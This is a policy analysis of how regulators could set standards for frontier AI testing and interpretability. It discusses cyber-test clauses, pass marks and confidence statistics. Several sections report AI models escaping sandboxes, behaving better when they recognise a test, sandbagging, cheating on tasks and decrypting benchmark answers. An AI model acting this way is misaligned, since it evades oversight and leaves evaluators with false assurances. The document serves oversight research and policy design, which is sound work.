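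| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Whether evaluators recorded their aims, settings and uncertainty | Which benchmark to use, and what score should cause concern |
| STREAM | 28 reporting criteria, each worth 0, half a point or 1 | Whether the test was any good |

STREAM is the easiest of the four to apply consistently, because it covers only the report. STREAM acknowledges that a report could meet every criterion even if its tests were badly flawed. Experts therefore still need to critique the tests, and a high STREAM score means that they have enough information to do so.

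### Tests, methods or a safety case

A regulator could prescribe the tests. Every developer would face the same questions, so the public could compare the results and a company would find it hard to choose an easy test for itself. The tests would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. The US government has begun to build some of what this would need. A programme that NIST launched in July tests volunteers' models on unseen data, with common scoring (NIST, 2026). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes another example, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and keeps private.

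Fixed tests go out of date quickly, and companies can optimise for them. Volkswagen rigged emissions tests of its diesel cars, which performed well in the official test but polluted far more on the road. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a familiar test could behave better during it than after deployment, even if no one at the company intended this.

A standard that prescribes methods avoids some of these problems, because a rule such as "keep the final questions unseen" still works when the questions change. The NIST draft, the International Network's guide and most of the Code's appendix take this approach. A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, also gives organisations a procedure for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). But two competent teams can follow the same method and choose tests of very different difficulty,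 so their results may not be comparable.

The regulator could instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long asked the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms for one. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it will not give novices serious help with a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help, citing capability tests. If the tests can't show that, it could argue that its safeguards block dangerous requests, citing the results of attempts to break them. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step in the argument.

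The Code already requires something close to a safety case. A signatory has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. This suits a field where test results are often inconclusive, because the developer has to explain why the uncertainty is tolerable.

The weakness is that the developer selects the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A persuasive document can hide such gaps in the evidence, so a regulator needs expert staff to find them.

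A standard can combine these approaches. Prescribed tests suit threats that experts can describe precisely and simulate safely, such as an attack on a computer network. Rules about method are more realistic for newer threats. A safety case is useful for both kinds of threat, since no test score alone can show that a release is safe. The Code combines rules about method with a safety argument, and the main thing it lacks is a small set of common tests.

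### Turning "test for serious cyber risk" into a usable clause

Two honest assessors could comply with the clause "test for serious cyber risk" in very different ways. One might ask the public version of a model 200 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Another might remove the safeguards, give the model hacking tools, and let it attack a simulated company for several days. The first could report a low risk and the second a high one.

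The Code narrows this down by describing the risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them much easier for less skilled people. This still doesn't say which attack to test. A more precise clause might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

1. The threat is a group with no professional hacking experience and €50,000 to spend on running the model. It wants to take control of a company's network from outside.
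2. The regulator supplies five simulated networks that it has never published. A professional has broken into each one, which confirms that the task is possible.
3. The assessor tests the final model with its safeguards off, using the best publicly available agent software. The assessor states the goal but gives no technical help. The simulated networks have no connection to the internet.
4. The model gets 12 attempts at each network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.
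5. An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves a secret file from the main server. Two people read the record of every success and reject any that relied on a flaw in the test. The assessor repeats any attempt in which the model refused.
6. The assessor tests the developer's previous model in the same way. The report gives both success rates with 95% confidence intervals, the stages of the attack that each model completed, and the average cost per success.
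7. If the average cost per success is below €50,000, the developer must treat the model as able to carry out the attack. It may release the model only with safeguards that an independent team has tried and failed to break for 20 business days.

Cost per success, which OpenAI recommends reporting, is more informative here than the success rate. Suppose each attempt costs €400 and the model succeeds twice in 60 attempts. The success rate is only 3%, but the 60 attempts cost €24,000, or €12,000 per success. The group in the clause could easily afford that, so the model would need the stronger safeguards.

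A result of no successes is harder to interpret. If the attempts are independent, 60 failures imply with 95% confidence that the average success rate on these networks is below about 5%. But a group with €50,000 could pay for 125 attempts. If the true rate were 1%, the group would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, while the assessor would have a 55% chance of seeing no successes. To show that the group would probably fail, the assessor would need about 540 attempts without a success, nine times the 60 the clause requires.

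Easier tasks can rule out the danger with less testing, so the clause requires a report of the stages that the model completed. A model that never gets past the first stage in 60 attempts is much less worrying than one that repeatedly reaches the last stage and fails. The clause could require extra attempts only for models that get close to finishing.

Results could still differ because one team may configure the agent software better than another, or because reviewers may disagree on whether a success was genuine. The regulator could measure these differences before the clause takes effect by asking two teams to test the same older model. STREAM went through a similar test when five people used a late draft to score two company reports, after which its wording was clarified. If the two teams' results differ by more than chance would explain, the clause needs more detail.

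The test also has to be safe to run, since it combines a capable model, hacking tools and weak safeguards. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two of its outside partners. US agencies have since issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. They include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. A cyber clause should make both compulsory. It should also require someone other than the person who set up the simulated network to check that the network is cut off from the internet.

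## Why is it hard to set a pass mark?

A developer may release a model that reaches the pass mark, but must add safeguards or wait if the model falls short. Examiners can set the mark with some confidence when they know how scores relate to later harm, as a transport agency can learn by comparing drivers' test results with their accidents. Regulators have almost no such data for frontier models, so they have to infer the risk from the test, and that inference can go wrong in several ways.

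### Models that recognise the test

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2, the version of its newest model with looser safeguards, more than 1,800 tasks in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that the company had deliberately weakened. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

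Some of this apparently large improvement in safety may be good behaviour that appears only in tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the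 effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour. A regulator would need that estimate, because the tests are still useful if the model merely became more polite, but close to worthless if it held back from something dangerous.

Recognition is unlikely to explain the whole drop in sandbox escapes. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had about the same recognition score, but Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1.

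In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), measured the effect directly in a small experiment. The task tempted the models to cheat, and one version of the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If a standard allowed cheating in up to 10% of attempts, Fable 5.2 would pass with the line and fail without it.

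The experiment took only a couple of days and used one line that had looked especially telling in earlier work, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. The design is still worth copying, and a standard could require assessors to run a test with and without an obvious cue and report the difference. A large difference would mean that good results in the test may not carry over to real use. A small difference would be weaker evidence, because the model may recognise the test even without the cue.

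The problem can arise even when a model isn't trying to fool anyone. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model, released in September 2025, openly showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed the related internal signals, misbehaviour rose in some cases, though the model remained at least as well behaved as its predecessors. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply made the model's ethical principles more salient to it, but could not rule out that this had lowered the rate of deception in its tests.

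Recognizing a test can also raise a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A regulator can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed number of points, because the score could be too high or too low.

### When a low score counts as a pass

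Developers benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, because anything that lowers a score makes the model look safer. A model might score low because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Models could do this because a person instructs them to or by their own choice, according to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Business Standard's account of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. A model with bad aims might sandbag to improve its chances of being deployed or to be monitored less.

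A model that could answer 80% of the questions in STREAM's laboratory quiz could deliberately get a third of those wrong and score 53%, below the undergraduates' 60%. Judging by the score alone, it would seem not to know the answers. Assessors can look for hidden ability by training a copy of the model on similar tasks and checking whether its score jumps, but this requires more access than most outside assessors get.

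Weak elicitation has the same effect unintentionally, and safeguards often cause it. When outside evaluators tested Fable 5, its filters flagged some of their tasks. In Anthropic's coding tool, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered those tasks instead, and the tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators using the programming interface got a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the product as customers would experience it, including refusals and substitute answers. Suppose the underlying model can solve 90% of the tasks and the filters block a fifth of them at random. Counting refusals as failures would give a score of 72%. That score fairly measures the product but seriously underestimates what an attacker could do after getting past the filters.

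An early version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, specified 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic replaced this rule in October 2024 because specific methods can become outdated. Much like the EU Code, the newer rule requires elicitation to match the effort the company expects from real adversaries. This is far harder for an outsider to check than a fixed percentage.

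### Stand-in tasks and worn-out tests

Assessors can't let people build a biological weapon to test whether a model helps them, so they use safer tasks, and the results can be hard to interpret. In February, when announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

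The system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a more realistic exercise. Participants used the model in two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Thirteen of 16 said they could not have completed the first task within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were.

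The model may therefore have saved people about three weeks of work on plans that graders rated as barely feasible. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. thezvi agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Setting that number in advance would stop Anthropic from calling every new result a modest step up, but experts would find it hard to say with confidence whether the danger begins at 20 working days or 40.

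Tests also become less useful as models improve. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level academic questions on which early models scored between 2.7% and 8%. Scores reached roughly 40–50% by February 2026, according to SciTechDaily. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with the help of tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A regulator who chose 50% as a warning threshold in early 2025, expecting it to be far off, would have seen models approach it within about a year.

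Once every new model scores near the top of a test, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a slightly less dangerous one. thezvi reports that this has essentially happened to ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's hacking benchmarks. Leaks can cause the same problem sooner, because answers to public benchmarks turn up in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model with web access can find them.

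### Best performance and reliable performance

Even on easy tasks, a model's result can depend heavily on whether the pass mark counts its best attempt or all of its attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

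On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a question family, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Part of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of getting four independent answers right in a row (0.97⁴). The researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

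A model's best performance matters more when a test measures a dangerous capability, but when it measures a safeguard, the regulator needs to know about the failures. If a filter stops 97% of dangerous requests, an attacker who can make 23 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one through.

Averages can hide weaknesses too. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but trailed the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 Max in perceiving colour. Counting accuracy stayed low, at 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall scores rose. An average over many hacking skills could also look moderate when a model excels at the one skill attackers lack. A standard therefore needs separate limits for the abilities that matter most.

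### What 30,000 clean tests would prove

If an assessor tests a model's safeguards 30,000 times and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 10,000. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the 95% limit.

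If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 permits up to 100 failures a day on average. A hundred rude replies would be a nuisance, but even one workable set of instructions for a pathogen could be a disaster. To show that failures happen less than once a day, the assessor would need about three million clean tests. Requiring a perfect record can also exclude a model that rarely fails. If the pass mark were no failures in 30,000 tests, a model that fails only once in 100,000 uses would have about a 26% chance of missing it.

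The calculation assumes that each test is an independent, random draw from the situations the model will meet after release. In practice, an assessor might reach 30,000 tests by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the model always fails in some kinds of situation and never in others, the repeats add no information and the assessor has only 300 independent observations. The limit is then 1 in 100, or 10,000 failures a day.

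Even the 300 scenarios aren't a random sample, because they are limited to what the assessors thought of. Real users will try things the assessors didn't imagine and connect the model to tools that didn't exist during the test. Attackers will search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards, and when one attacker finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. A failure that random testing would find once in ten million tries could then become common within a day. The 1 in 10,000 figure is therefore useful for accidents in ordinary use, provided the tests resemble that use, but it is a poor guide to determined misuse.

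### Time, money and rules that age

Running many tests is much cheaper for short conversations than for long agent tasks. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost about $1,200. Input tokens cost $8 per million, so one simulated network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens, the highest that UK AISI used, would cost at least $800 before any discount, and 30,000 of them would cost at least $24 million. Assessors can therefore look for rare failures in chat but can hardly do so in long autonomous work, where a failure could do more damage.

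Time is just as scarce. The EU Code's example of 20 business days is enough for many automated tests but not for a long laboratory study. Outside assessors may have to rely partly on the developer's results. METR's comments on Mythos 5.2, for example, include Anthropic's report that the model outperformed earlier models on AI research tasks. thezvi suspects that METR could not run many tests itself.

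More frequent testing doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's policy originally called for a comprehensive assessment at least every three months. In 2024 it changed the interval to six months of improvements after pretraining, or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms. It had found that the shorter interval made teams spend their time running evaluations instead of developing better ones.

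Any rule that names particular tests or scores will also become outdated quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A legislature that needs a year to amend a threshold would still be debating a response to the first model when the third came out.

### How Anthropic's thresholds moved

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the oldest attempts to tie release decisions to test results. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability level. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it admitted that these levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a level, but the company could not tell whether they had reached it. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty left it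 with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic had already run into this problem in 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). That year it stopped using tests specified in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer, because the science wasn't mature enough for the company to determine how wide a buffer should be.

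The threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, models would reach the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that makes further acceleration likely and plausibly results largely from automation.

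The release of Mythos 5.2 shows how hard such a line is to apply. Anthropic concluded at release that its internal use of the model did not double the rate of progress. thezvi disputes this, citing a point estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model, the estimate was 2 or more. METR had separately estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, though that figure concerned a later internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its stock-market listing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the rule covers expected as well as observed progress, but an outsider who read only the first would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not met the threshold.

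METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. thezvi speculates that Anthropic may have weakened the model on purpose to stay below the threshold. The evidence for that is thin, and weakening a model is a legitimate way to meet a release rule. But that change would do little to reduce this risk if the company kept using the stronger version for its own research.

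On 26 May, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The February wording covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording lowers the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19, but the model must now be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. About two weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and judged it to be below the new threshold. In the system card, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

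Anthropic says the revision tracks the threat better, and it may be right. The earlier wording required greater damage, so Mythos 5 might not have met it either. But a developer is not really subject to a pass mark if it can redefine the threshold shortly before assessing a model that is close to it. Anthropic also benefits from flexible rules, which is a reason to treat its account of the science with some caution. Still, thezvi, a frequent critic, also describes the company's threshold decisions as "a function of vibes", but thinks most turn out well.

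### Deciding without a precise line

Regulators can still make reasonable decisions with imperfect tests, for example by combining several kinds of evidence. Help Net Security reports that for the 5.2 models, Anthropic draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. Suppose three checks would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests, all three could miss it 20% of the time. A standard should therefore require evidence with different weaknesses, such as records of real internal use alongside staged tests.

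Incidents count as evidence too. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of what models had done during the summer's cybersecurity evaluations.

A regulator could also add a safety margin by comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate. An estimate of 1.88 with an upper limit of 2.28 would then count as reaching a threshold of 2. This would give the developer a reason to pay for better measurements, since the model could pass if the interval were narrower.

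However, wide margins make a model less useful. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, including harmless ones. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

A false alarm does much less harm if crossing a threshold leads to closer scrutiny instead of a ban. In 2024, Anthropic changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate on their own. Reaching it no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but did prompt more evaluations and faster preparation of those safeguards. A regulator can set such a checkpoint low, because a false alarm leads to only a few weeks of extra testing. Developers also have less reason to game the test. Scrutiny could become a routine step with no consequences, so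 the regulator has to specify what the developer must do if the extra tests are also inconclusive.

Finally, a standard can include a schedule for revising it. A law could define the harm to prevent and leave the tests and thresholds to an agency that reviews them every six months. The agency could retire a test once several models score near the top, and run the old and new tests side by side for a while so that results stay comparable. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so frequent revision is feasible, at least for a company. To avoid the problem with the May revision, the agency should fix the thresholds for each model before assessing it and apply changes only to the next one.

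## What could an interpretability standard require?

An interpretability standard would specify what a developer has to find out about the inside of a model, or let others find out, before releasing it. From weakest to strongest, a regulator could require developers to:

1. disclose whether and how they used internal methods;
2. give outside assessors white-box access, meaning permission to inspect or alter the model's internals;
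3. carry out specified internal checks and report the results;
4. show that the model passes a set interpretability threshold.

Most proposals so far support disclosure, access or more research. Nobody seems to have publicly backed the threshold, and one of the best-known advocates of interpretability opposed mandatory tests in 2025.

### The older duty to explain a decision

One published specification has "interpretability" in its title, but it mostly addresses how to explain particular decisions. If a bank uses software to refuse someone a mortgage, for example, the law may entitle the applicant to know why, in which case the bank can't use a model whose decisions nobody can explain. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, uses "explainability" for why a model made a particular decision and "interpretability" for how it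 works internally.

The applicant needs the reason for one decision, while a regulator needs to know how a frontier model will behave in millions of future conversations. A correct explanation of the refusal wouldn't show whether the model can tell a safety test from real use, and a probe that detects when the model recognizes a test wouldn't help the applicant.

ISO/IEC (2025), a joint effort of two international standards bodies, published the specification TS 6254 in September 2025. It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and defines it as the property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It covers what users, developers, auditors and regulators may want from an explanation, and how those needs arise over a system's life, from first design to retirement. It also sorts methods into groups, such as models people can read directly and tools that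 analyse a model after training.

TS 6254 helps organisations choose a method but doesn't set a score that a system must reach. Its vocabulary would still be useful in a frontier standard. A late draft from ISO/IEC distinguishes "local" explanations of a single output from "global" explanations of how a model typically works, and notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. Someone who can download a model's weights therefore can't necessarily understand how it works.

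The older duty has also had problems. According to Ramachandram and colleagues, few regulations define a sufficient explanation. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, write that companies can manipulate SHAP, a common tool for estimating how much each input contributed to a decision, so that it attributes the decision to harmless inputs when it depends on a sensitive one, such as ethnicity. A frontier standard that required an explanation but no check of its accuracy would have the same weakness.

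### Why Amodei rejected a mandate in 2025

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the case for examining models' internal workings. He argues that developers grow models through training instead of designing each part, so they can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Deception is especially hard to detect with external tests, because a deceptive model would try to hide it. Amodei compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists.

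His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. He expected formal versions of this scan to become a key part of how companies test and release their most capable models.

As early evidence, he describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging but limited evidence for a release test, because the teams knew there was a flaw to find, while an assessor examining a new model wouldn't know whether it had one.

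Amodei nevertheless rejected a legal duty to perform such scans "at least at this stage", because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. He recommended that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported export controls on chips to China. He thought a lead of one or two years would let democracies spend some of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

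His own forecasts raise a problem for this position. He expected a reliable scan between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic had a more ambitious internal goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. If reliable scans take as long as he expected, companies would release very powerful models for years before anyone could scan them properly, and a disclosure rule wouldn't stop them.

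However, Amodei's objection is mainly that nobody knew what to write, so it weakens if someone drafts a clause that assessors can apply. The sample clauses below show how far this is possible. Their figures are illustrative.

### Disclosing whether and how the developer looked inside

> With each new frontier model, the developer must state publicly whether it examined the model's internals before release. If it did, it must name the model version, the methods and the risks they addressed. It must also report all results, including inconclusive ones, and say whether any affected the release decision. If it did not examine the internals, it must explain why.

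A developer that did no interpretability work could comply with a two-sentence statement. The regulator could check that the statement exists, but would need internal records or a whistleblower to find out whether the developer had left out an awkward result. The clause would mainly help outsiders compare companies. If four of the five leading developers reported checks for deception and the fifth reported none, customers and journalists could ask why.

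This is close to what Amodei recommended. He argued that disclosure would let companies learn from each other and show the public which ones behave more responsibly. Anthropic, his company, would also benefit, because it invests heavily in interpretability and he hoped to turn that into a commercial advantage. Competitors could comply at little expense, so this conflict of interest is a minor concern, but it would be serious if Anthropic proposed a mandatory test based on its own methods.

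Anthropic had suggested that California law could move towards transparency about safety practices, but the law that California passed later in 2025 doesn't mention interpretability. Neither do the developer obligations in the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Its proposals would require system cards to summarise "testing methodologies and results" and safety frameworks to describe how the developer evaluates each risk. A company that relied on interpretability methods would probably describe them under those headings, but a company that had never examined its model's internals wouldn't have to disclose that.

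The omission fits the rest of the framework, which specifies the risks developers must assess and mostly lets them choose the methods. That is sensible for obligations meant to last. But a disclosure clause wouldn't require any particular method, and a legislature could add it to the system card requirements in a sentence or two.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also describes disclosure as helpful. The memo aims to identify which companies do enough interpretability work, so that the government can direct funding and tax credits accordingly, but it suggests that disclosure alone would probably not allow such a ranking. One company might list ten methods that found nothing useful, while another lists a single method that exposed a serious flaw.

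### Giving outside assessors white-box access

> At least 20 business days before release, the developer must let a qualified outside assessor run its own analysis code on the final model. The assessor must be able to record the model's activations, change them while the model runs, and train probes on them. The developer may prevent the assessor from copying the weights. The assessor must publish a summary that lists any access the developer refused.

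A developer would comply with this requirement by providing the access, whatever the assessor finds. The regulator could check whether the assessor was able to perform each operation on the right version of the model, and for how long. Because a developer could still obstruct the work with a slow connection or poor documentation, the assessor rather than the developer writes the summary.

Companies worry that this kind of access could lead to theft of the weights. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) describe a technical answer in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, which they submitted to the US government in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. Their system, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), lets researchers send analysis code to the secure computers that hold the model. The code runs there, and only the results come back. The developer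 can monitor the work and limit how much data leaves. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, smuggling out one terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days.

The submission asks for sustained funding for projects such as NDIF, dedicated computing resources, and a NIST working group on interpretability and control standards. It doesn't ask Congress to make access a condition of release. The access it describes would serve a much wider group than safety assessors, including start-ups that want to build products on the internals of other companies' models.

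The four researchers stand to gain from these proposals. Bau directs NDIF, and two of his co-authors helped found organisations that sell or carry out interpretability work. But their complaint about access was easy to verify. They wrote that research on the internals of reasoning models was then concentrated on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no way to study those of its own, better models. Without a rule or an agreement, outside assessors can study the internals only of models whose developers choose to open them.

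The Federation of American Scientists suggests using voluntary agreements to get access to AI systems. Government agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations would jointly test systems intended for high-stakes national security uses by attacking them, then study the internal causes of the weaknesses they found. This would give assessors practice on real systems before a law depended on their work, though a company that wanted to hide a problem could decline to take part.

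Anthropic's framework would require developers to give evaluators unredacted reports, access to their most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It doesn't specify access to activations, but one of its options would let a government agency act if an evaluator lacked the time or access for a "high-integrity evaluation". An agency could interpret this to include white-box access for risks such as deception, where behaviour alone is weak evidence. Developers would probably contest that interpretation, so a legislature that wants white-box access should require it explicitly.

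### Carrying out specified internal checks

A clause that required "appropriate interpretability analysis" would be nearly empty, because any chart of a model's activations might qualify. A usable clause has to begin with a narrow question. Test recognition is a good candidate, since it affects how far a regulator can trust the other safety tests:

An interpretability standard could require the developer to train a probe on the final model to detect when the model treats a situation as a test. An outside assessor would measure the probe's errors on examples the developer has never seen, using similar formatting for test and non-test examples. The developer would run the probe during every safety test on which the release decision depends, and report how often it detects that the model recognizes a test. The developer would then repeat at least 300 of the flagged sessions while suppressing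 the internal signal that the probe detects. As a control, it would repeat them again while suppressing a random signal of the same strength, and it would report how often the model misbehaves in each case. The standard would also prohibit the developer from training the model on the probe's output.

The developer complies by doing this work properly and reporting the results, even if they are alarming. A regulator could then interpret the figures. Suppose the probe detects 90% of real cases of recognition and wrongly flags 5% of other sessions. If it flags 390 of 1,000 safety tests, the model probably recognised about 400 of them, since 90% of 400 plus 5% of 600 is 390. Without the error rates, the regulator couldn't tell how far the true figure was from 390.

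Suppose the model misbehaves in 3 of the 300 repeated sessions when neither signal is suppressed, in 18 when the recognition signal is suppressed, and in 4 when the random signal is suppressed. This suggests that the model had been behaving better because it recognised the test. If suppressing the random signal had also led to 18 cases, the more likely explanation would be that altering the model's activations had disrupted it.

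The ban on training against the probe comes from a warning in Amodei's essay. If a developer trains a model to stop triggering a probe, the model may learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. He recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam and not consulting it too often during training, because each correction reveals a little of the exam. An assessor could check the training records for direct use of the probe. Informal use, such as adjusting the next training run after seeing a bad result, would be much harder to detect.

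Sengupta and colleagues at Lexsi Labs make the broadest case for standard checks of this kind. They argue that auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers need evidence of what causes a model's behaviour as well as records of how it behaved. Activation patching can provide such evidence. A researcher copies activations from a run in which the model behaves correctly into one in which it doesn't. If one component's activations restore the correct behaviour, that component probably helps cause it. A certifier could repeat the experiment on each new version of the model to check whether a safety mechanism still works the same way.

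Sengupta and colleagues give good reasons why these buyers of assurance would want evidence about a model's internals, but their examples of audits are hypothetical. They acknowledge that activation patching doesn't yet scale to frontier models, that several explanations can fit the same behaviour, and that the field lacks standard benchmarks. They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning accounts of a model's workings that are persuasive but fail under scrutiny. An auditor who accepted such an account could make a dangerous model look safer than if nobody had examined it.

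Internal methods go out of date as quickly as evaluations do. Sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's tangled activations into millions of recognisable concepts, were among the most prominent interpretability tools in 2024. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving this work lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a sceptical commentary. A law requiring sparse autoencoders would have held every developer to a method that a leading laboratory was moving away from. Here too, the law could state the question developers must answer and let a technical body choose the method.

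Both US proposals suggest a role for NIST. Bau and colleagues want its working group to codify best practices and shared technical standards. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST could develop metrics and benchmarks, but calls this "potentially premature". Both groups are asking for preparatory work, and neither has drafted a check that developers would have to run.

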